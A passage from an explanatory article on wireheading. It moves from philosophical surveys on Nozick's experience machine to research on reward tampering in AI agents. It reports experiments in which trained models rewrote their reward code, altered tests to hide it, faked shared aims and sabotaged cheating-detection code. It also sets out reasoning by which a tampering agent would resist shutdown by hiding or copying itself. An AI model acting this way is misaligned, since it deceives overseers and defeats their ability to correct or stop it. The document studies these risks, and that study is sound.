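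Buscicchi considers a related possibility, that people refuse to plug in because the thought of it upsets them now. Their refusal might then come from avoiding a small immediate displeasure rather than from valuing something besides pleasure, much as many people put off going to the dentist although they know they will suffer more later. This could be part of the explanation, but nobody can tell from the percentages whether it is.

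An evolutionary explanation of any attachment to reality would not favour hedonism, because natural selection presumably gave us our liking for pleasure too. If an evolved origin is a reason to distrust the attachment, it is also a reason to distrust the liking.

### Do philosophers answer more reliably?

If ordinary people misunderstand the machine, researchers could ask philosophers instead. Philosophers have practice in ignoring irrelevant details, so their answers might be better evidence about what is valuable. Löhr gave philosophers and others several versions of the story to see whether their answers were consistent.

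The philosophers were only slightly more consistent. But among those who preferred reality, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of people without philosophical training gave reasons that ignored part of the story or added to it. Löhr's sorting of reasons is crude, since it depends on someone's judgement of which reasons are relevant, but the results give little support to the idea that philosophers' refusals deserve extra weight.

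The 77 per cent in the PhilPapers poll may also partly reflect a bias from philosophers' training. Many learned as students that one should refuse the machine, because textbooks presented it as the standard refutation of hedonism.

### Refusing and judging that a life goes worse

A mother might think that the machine would give her the best possible life and still refuse to leave her children. Her refusal would not be evidence against hedonism about well-being, because she would be giving up what she thinks is best for herself. She might also refuse because she doubts that the person in the machine would still be her. The philosopher Ben Bramble thinks the machine might replace her with someone else by altering her memories, in which case the bliss would not be hers.

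The surveys differ in how well they separate these questions. PhilPapers asked philosophers only whether they would enter. In *Editors' thoughts*, its organisers wonder if they should have asked whether entering is rational. That would not have solved the problem, because it can be rational to make a sacrifice for someone else. Weijers and Rowland both ask what would be best for Boris himself, which is much closer to what hedonism is about.

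People may still find it hard to separate what is good for them from what is morally good. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raise this doubt about comparing two lives that feel the same, such as those of Crisp's P and Q. Unlike the person on the machine, the novelist whose books exist gives pleasure to readers. We may prefer the novelist's life because it does more good, and mistake this preference for a judgement that the life is better for the novelist.

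### Would people call a wirehead happy?

The ordinary meaning of "happy" adds to the confusion. In *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness* (2011), Jonathan Phillips, Luke Misenheimer and Joshua Knobe asked people about a woman who enjoys her days and feels good about her life. In one version she is devoted to her children, and in another she pursues a celebrity lifestyle. People were more likely to call the devoted mother happy, although both women felt equally good. When the woman felt bad, how she lived made little difference to whether people called her unhappy. Phillips and other colleagues later found that even academics who study happiness are influenced by whether a person lives a morally good life when they judge whether that person is happy.

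People judge animals in a similar way. *More than a feeling* describes an experiment in which 502 Americans read about a chimpanzee that felt either good or bad and lived either a natural, healthy life or an unnatural, unhealthy one. When the chimpanzee felt good, people rated it as happier if its life was natural and healthy. They also thought an animal was doing better overall if it lived naturally but felt bad than if it lived unnaturally but felt good.

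These findings support Smart's suggestion that calling someone "happy" partly expresses approval. They also suggest that many people would hesitate to call a wirehead happy, however good the current felt. The inference about wireheads is uncertain because Phillips's celebrity leads a morally bad life, and a wirehead need not harm anyone. The chimpanzees are a closer comparison, but their poor health counted against them as well as their unnatural life.

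Ng uses "happy" only for how people feel, so this reluctance does not refute him. But when he promises to make people happier, many listeners will think he is also promising a better life. Surveys that ask whether a wirehead is "happy" would be a poor test of whether stimulation feels good.

### From what people prefer to what is good

Even a perfect survey could show only that people value reality for its own sake, and people can value things that do them no good, as Silverstein's example of smokers illustrates. A careful critic of hedonism therefore also argues that the best explanation of why so many people value reality is that it is good for them.

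Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, object to this argument by denying that a large majority prefers reality once the story is clear, and that the value of reality best explains why people prefer it when they do. The surveys support both objections to Nozick's original story, because details that should not matter change the answers so much. But they do not show that people care only about pleasure. Forty-five per cent chose reality for Boris even though it meant much less pleasure, and most of Rowland's participants said that reality mattered in itself.

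Smith doubts that surveys can test the machine at all, because people filling in a form do not feel what they would feel if the choice were real. Buscicchi answers that calm people may judge better. He is right if the aim is to find out what is valuable, but Smith's point matters for predicting how many people would buy a stimulator. The 53 per cent who accepted an imaginary pill did not have to pay for it or worry about side effects.

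How much the percentages matter also depends on the theory of well-being. Hedonists hold that the machine would be good even for people who refuse it, no matter how many refuse. For a desire theorist, each person's considered answer helps determine what is good for that person. On that view, most people would be worse off in the machine, but the 16 per cent of Weijers's students who wanted to enter it might be better off there, even though nearly everything they believed about their lives would be false.

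## Do artificial agents wirehead themselves?

Researchers have asked whether a program that learns by collecting reward would tamper with its own reward if it could. People can refuse a pleasure machine because they care about more than how they feel, but such a program may have no goal besides reward. Researchers have studied the question with mathematics, small simulated worlds and, more recently, language models.

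### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training makes the agent more likely to act in ways that bring a large total reward.

Sensors record what has happened, a program called the reward function turns that record into a number, and the agent receives the number as its reward. People often train the reward function by rating the agent's work, and they update it when they find mistakes. In a video game, the agent normally can't reach any of these parts. But a robot or an AI office assistant acts in the same world as its sensors, its reward function and the people who rate it, so it might be able to change any of them.

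*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls such interference reward tampering and classifies it by the part the agent alters.

| What the agent alters | Example |
|---|---|
| The reward function | A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run any code by making certain moves, so a capable agent could set its own score |
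| The feedback that trains the function | A robot that receives wireless updates from its maker writes its own update, which gives it the highest reward for everything |
| The inputs to the function | A self-driving car finds a fault in its satellite receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving |

Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with feedback as a kind of tampering with the reward function, because both end up changing the function. In their examples, a rat with an electrode tampers with its reward function, while a person in virtual reality tampers with the inputs. The same distinction separates the wirehead, who changes the response to the world, from the person in Nozick's tank, who changes what seems to be happening in it.

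An agent can also score well by exploiting a badly chosen reward function without altering anything. This is reward hacking rather than tampering, but the two can be hard to tell apart. A robot hand learned to hover between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, class this as reward hacking, not wireheading. But Everitt and colleagues would count holding a picture in front of the camera as tampering with inputs, and the hand did something very similar.

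### When tampering pays

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 for every step it spends packing boxes. It could instead walk to the computer that stores its reward, which takes *k* steps and earns nothing, and set its reward to 10 a step from then on. Over *T* steps packing earns *T* and tampering earns 10(*T* − *k*), so tampering wins when

10(*T* − *k*) > *T*.

If the walk takes 9 steps and the robot plans for 20, tampering earns 110 and packing earns 20.

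The result depends mainly on how far ahead the robot plans. If the walk takes 9 steps, the two plans earn the same reward over 10 steps, and tampering earns more over any longer period. Even if the reward for packing rises to 5 a step, packing earns 100 over 20 steps, while tampering earns 110.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) demonstrated the role of planning with a simulated agent that looked six steps ahead. The agent searched a maze for a source of reward until it came within six steps of a tile that would change its perceptions, then went straight to the tile. After that, everything it perceived carried the highest reward, and it never did anything useful again.

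### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world and runs any program the agent gives it, letting the agent choose its own observations. They considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power. One seeks reward, one seeks a fixed goal, one tries to predict its next observation, and one tries to learn as much as it can about its surroundings.

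Take the agent that seeks reward, and suppose that the most it can earn is 1 a step. Let *p* be how likely it thinks it is that the box exists, and *r* the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Trying the box is worth at least *p*, because a working box can supply a reward of 1 at every step. Leaving it alone is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would earn the full 1 in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

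*p* > 1 / (2 − *r*).

If honest work earns 0.5 a step, this happens by the time the agent is two-thirds sure that there is a box.

The agent with a fixed goal also uses the box, to make it look as if it has reached its goal. The prediction agent uses it to produce a sequence that is easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box, because the box can show only what the agent has programmed it to show.

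Any agent that judges its success by observations it can control, not just one that seeks reward, can therefore have an incentive to tamper with them. But Ring and Orseau study agents too powerful for anyone to build, and they argue for most of their conclusions informally instead of proving them strictly.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

Computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested a remedy in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite all of their own code. He proposed that an agent should judge every possible future by its current reward function, even if it would have a different one by then.

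The warehouse robot's present reward function gives 1 for each step of packing and nothing for anything else. By that standard, 20 steps of packing are worth 20. Walking to the computer, changing the reward and then standing idle is worth 0, although the robot would receive 110. If it went back to packing immediately after the change, it would have only 11 steps left, so that plan would be worth at most 11, and the robot keeps packing instead. Yudkowsky reasoned the same way when he refused the pill that would give him the joy of discovery, judging the future with the pill by what he valued before taking it.

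An agent that reasons this way may also resist correction. Everitt and colleagues show this with a simulated grid of rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the reward function by stepping on certain squares.

| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
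| It maximises whatever reward it will receive | Changes the payments so that rocks and diamonds both pay, and collects both |
| It uses its present reward function and foresees that a new one would change its later behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| It uses its present reward function and ignores the effect of any change on its later behaviour | Leaves the payments alone, does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
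| It treats the user's corrections as evidence of what the user wants | Goes to the user first and then collects diamonds |

The agent that avoids the user protects its present goal, because it foresees that a corrected agent would stop collecting rocks. An agent that ignores this effect is easier to correct, but it also does not protect its reward function from accidents. The agent that learns from corrections resembles the machines Stuart Russell wants, which are never certain what people prefer. Its designers have to specify in advance how corrections relate to the user's wishes, and it might question the user more forcefully than the user would like.

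These results also depend on assumptions about the world. For example, if other agents could read an agent's reward function, the agent might change that function to convince them that it would cooperate.

An agent that judges its actions by its present reward function may still tamper with that function's inputs. Suppose the robot's reward function counts the packed boxes in view of its camera. If the robot taped a picture of ten packed boxes over the lens, its present reward function would give it a reward of 10 at every step. Bill Hibbard proposed calculating reward from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its sensors. The robot's model would still represent the real boxes as empty, so the picture would not increase its reward.

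In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard compares this design with his concern for his own health and relationships. He admits that an agent with a bad model of the world will make bad choices. For example, a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. But Hibbard thinks such an agent's problems will be simpler than wireheading. The greater difficulty is that the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which is hard when the agent is a neural network that people only partly understand.

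### Would a trained agent pursue reward at all?

In the examples so far, the agent's goal is to receive reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent could come to have this goal even if its designers intended another. In their account, when people send a large reward to show that they like something about the world, the agent has to work out what they liked. It may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

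"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a box with a screen that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience fits two explanations equally well: reward depends on the number on the screen, or it depends on what the camera sees. The agent could test them by holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera. The card would produce the maximum reward, so the agent would have a reason to keep it there and stop anyone from removing it. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the paper, concluded in a separate article that humanity probably would not survive the use of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

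Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, rejected the starting point in an essay of the same year, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In the most common training methods, reward is not something the agent looks for. It is a number that the training program uses to adjust the agent after it acts. In simplified form, the change to the agent's network is

learning rate × reward × the adjustment that makes the last action more likely.

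An agent that earns reward for packing boxes becomes more likely to pack them. It may develop something like an interest in boxes, but the training formula doesn't require it to represent or care about reward, so reward need not become its goal.

Suppose the warehouse robot moves at random in four directions early in training, and only one sequence of nine moves leads to the computer. It has a 1 in 262,144 chance of finding that sequence on any attempt. In 10,000 attempts it will probably never reach the computer, so training will never strengthen the habit of going there. A trained robot may therefore not follow the plan that earns more, even though the earlier calculation gave 110 for that plan and 20 for the other.

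Cohen's agent does not need to find the computer by chance, because it forms theories about where its reward comes from and plans accordingly. Turner's agent might understand that the computer would give it reward and still not go there, because its training has made it care about boxes. Human behavior gives Turner's view some support, since most people know that heroin feels good and never try it.

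The disagreement is therefore largely about what training teaches a capable agent to pursue. If an agent trains on thousands of unrelated tasks, a high score may be the only goal they share, and pursuing the score may be the simplest habit that works for all of them. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about rewards and tests. Turner gives good reasons to think that agents need not pursue reward, but these reasons don't rule out that some will.

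### What trained agents have done

Experimenters have easily produced reward tampering when an agent can discover it during training. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a three-dimensional world in which an agent had to collect apples. They stored its reward as the distance between two blocks in the same room, so the agent could change the reward by moving a block. An agent trained on this reward ignored the apples, went directly to the blocks and carried them around, which earned it far more reward than collecting apples could.

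They also tested two other designs. An agent that learned by copying demonstrations collected apples and left the blocks alone. Another agent received advice, also through blocks, on the value of each possible action, and chose whichever action would immediately bring the best advice. It usually collected apples, but when going for an apple brought it right beside a block, it picked up the block.

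Cohen and colleagues discuss how tampering might be prevented by having agents copy people or care only about the near future, though they have concerns about each approach. The agent that took advice shows a limit of the second. An agent that does not plan ahead won't make a long journey to its reward register, but it may still tamper if its work takes it there.

An agent trained to cheat in other ways can go on to tamper with its own reward without having practised doing so, though language models rarely did in one experiment. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, first flattery and later altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave a model access to the code that computed its reward. It rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 700, and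 in seven of these it also changed the tests that might have exposed it. A model without this training never tampered in 100,000 trials.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes how learning to cheat affected a model's other behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic gave the model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those methods worked. One method ended the test program early so that it reported success, which is close to tampering with inputs. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly elsewhere. It pretended to share its developers' aims, and in about 12 per cent of trials it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other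 bad behaviour disappeared.

This fits Turner's view quite well. The same rewards produced different models with and without the permission, apparently because cheating meant something different in each case. The researchers had taught the model the tricks and chosen tasks vulnerable to them, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen by accident.

### Models that mark their own work

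Africa and Ting tested the simplest form of tampering, in which a model sets its own reward. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit sums, judge whether film reviews were favourable, and summarise news stories in a sentence. In the first version, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In the second, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect. In the third, the model's grade was its reward.

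They first proved that a model in the last version should always give itself full marks. If the highest reward is 1 and honest grading earns at most 0.8, the model loses at least 0.2 each time it grades itself honestly. It gains nothing later in return, because full marks will always be available.

The experiment's results largely matched the proof's prediction. When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, but its accuracy was only about 0.05. When outside marking set the reward, both were about 0.20. Llama's grades exceeded its accuracy by 0.92 when they set the reward and by 0.55 when they did not. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and tying the grades to reward added about 0.37. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap was only about 0.20 even when grades set the reward.

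This shows that models find an easy way to inflate their reward, but it is a weak test of temptation. When the grade was the whole reward, good summaries added nothing to it, so the models had no competing reason to learn the task. Mistral still got about 75 per cent of its sums right while inflating its grades. Rewarding a model for accuracy as well as for its grade would better test whether it would give up honest work.

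### Tampering with a reward that has a limit

One proposed safeguard is to limit how much reward an agent can get. If tampering can bring only a small, fixed amount, an agent should have little reason to tamper instead of doing its task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this with agents that had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The reward for reaching the goal was at most 1 and decreased the longer the agent took.

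The agents also had three artificial needs that worked like hunger. The need to explore fell when an agent saw a new view, the need to grasp fell when it picked something up, and the need to open fell when it opened a door. Each need started at 0.5 and grew with time. The agent's total discomfort was

*D* = explore² + grasp² + open²,

which starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. At each step the agent received a reward equal to the fall in *D*, or a penalty if *D* rose. Rises and falls cancel over time, so an agent could never get more than 0.75 from its needs, however often it satisfied them.

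Metoyer then gave some agents a button that set all three needs to zero. The best plan was to press it once or twice and then go to the goal. This plan was worth at least 1.46 in every layout that Metoyer checked, while an agent that never reached the goal could get at most 0.75. The button therefore gave agents no good reason to abandon the task, but most of them failed anyway. Across four settings, only 2 of 80 training runs with the button produced an agent that reliably reached the goal, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a second task, none of the 20 runs with the button succeeded, compared with all 20 without it.

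In one of these settings, Metoyer also varied the cost of pressing the button.

| Reward from needs | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|
| No needs, only the reward for reaching the goal | 11 |
| Needs without a button | 20 |
| Needs with a free button | 1 |
| Needs with a button that costs 0.01 a press | 3 |
| Needs with a button that costs 0.1 a press | 20 |
| Needs with a button that costs 1 a press | 20 |

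The needs helped the agents learn, but made learning much harder once the agents could satisfy them directly. A modest penalty for pressing restored the benefit. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep pressing at a penalty of 0.1 and fail, but they recovered fully. In all, 9 of the project's 23 hypotheses failed.

Unlike rats at a lever, the agents with the free button seldom pressed it. In the same setting they did so on about 6 per cent of steps, less than the 14 per cent expected if they chose among their seven actions at random. Their behaviour was close to random overall, and they often picked up the key but seldom opened the door. Metoyer suggests that even occasional presses kept their needs so low that little more satisfaction was available. The frequent small rewards for pressing may then have masked the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer did not test this explanation,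 and used only one learning method on two simple tasks.

The result complicates the usual theory of tampering, which concerns what an agent's best plan would be. Here the best plan included the task, but the agents still failed to learn it. Proving that an agent has no incentive to abandon its task therefore does not guarantee that a real learning program will do the task.

### How like a human wirehead?

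The mathematics does not require an agent to feel anything when its reward rises. Reward for these programs means what it meant to Skinner, something that makes behaviour more likely, and even in animals "wanting" a reward can occur without "liking" it. A hedonist who values an electrode for the pleasure it gives therefore has no reason to value a program's high reward without separate evidence that the program feels pleasure. Even if a program had feelings, its reward might not be what pleased it.

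The warehouse robot also needs no craving, because it can work out, before ever going to the computer, that doing so would bring more reward. Rats and people, by contrast, usually come to crave stimulation after they have experienced it. Trained agents can develop habits that look more like compulsion. When Metoyer's agents had no button but their needs grew quickly, nine out of ten learned to drop the key and pick it up again repeatedly. This relieved one need while the other two stayed high, and it left the agents worse off than when they began. The word "craving" would describe only this behaviour, since no one measured an underlying urge.

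Drugs often lose their effect because the brain adjusts to them, but an artificial agent's reward of 10 stays at 10 unless a designer makes it fade. Something partly similar can happen when agents learn. Africa and Ting's training method compared each reward with a running average of earlier ones. Once a model gave itself nearly full marks every time, the average caught up and the model had little left to learn from, though it went on giving itself high marks.

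Evolution, upbringing and experience have given a person who considers an electrode other things to care about, such as friends, plans and a dislike of being useless, and she can refuse the current because of them. The rats in Olds's box had a history too, but they had no way of knowing what the lever would do to them. A reward maximiser in a mathematical model has no such reasons to refuse unless its designers supply them, for example by making it judge the future by its present reward function. If Turner is right, trained agents resemble people more closely than these models do, because training also leaves them with attachments to particular things.

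Human wireheading mainly threatens the user and the user's family, while a tampering agent usually harms the people relying on its work. Kumar and colleagues imagine a trading firm whose AI system alters the calculation of the firm's profits. The firm believes it owns a million dollars in assets until it tries to sell them and gets ten dollars. Ring and Orseau write that, from its own perspective, such an agent is just doing its job. Tampering could also be bad for the agent if it has interests, but none of these experiments tested whether it does.

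People often picture a wirehead as someone who lies still and wants nothing else, and Aslanides's agent comes close to this. Other agents might become more active. Ring and Orseau considered agents whose code the world could alter or delete. In the case they worked through, an agent that could give itself full reward behaved exactly like one whose only goal was to survive, because it could lose reward only if its code were altered or deleted.

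The warehouse robot would have the same motive. If someone has a 1 in 100 chance of switching it off at each step, it can expect about 100 more steps with a reward of 10 at each, for a total of 1,000. Reducing the chance to 1 in 1,000 would raise the expected total to 10,000. A robot that planned that far ahead would have a strong reason to hide, copy itself or keep people away from the computer. An agent that planned only a few steps ahead, or had learned a habit of pressing a button, would not. Human wireheads may also defend their supply, as Portenoy's patient did when she demanded her device back from her family.
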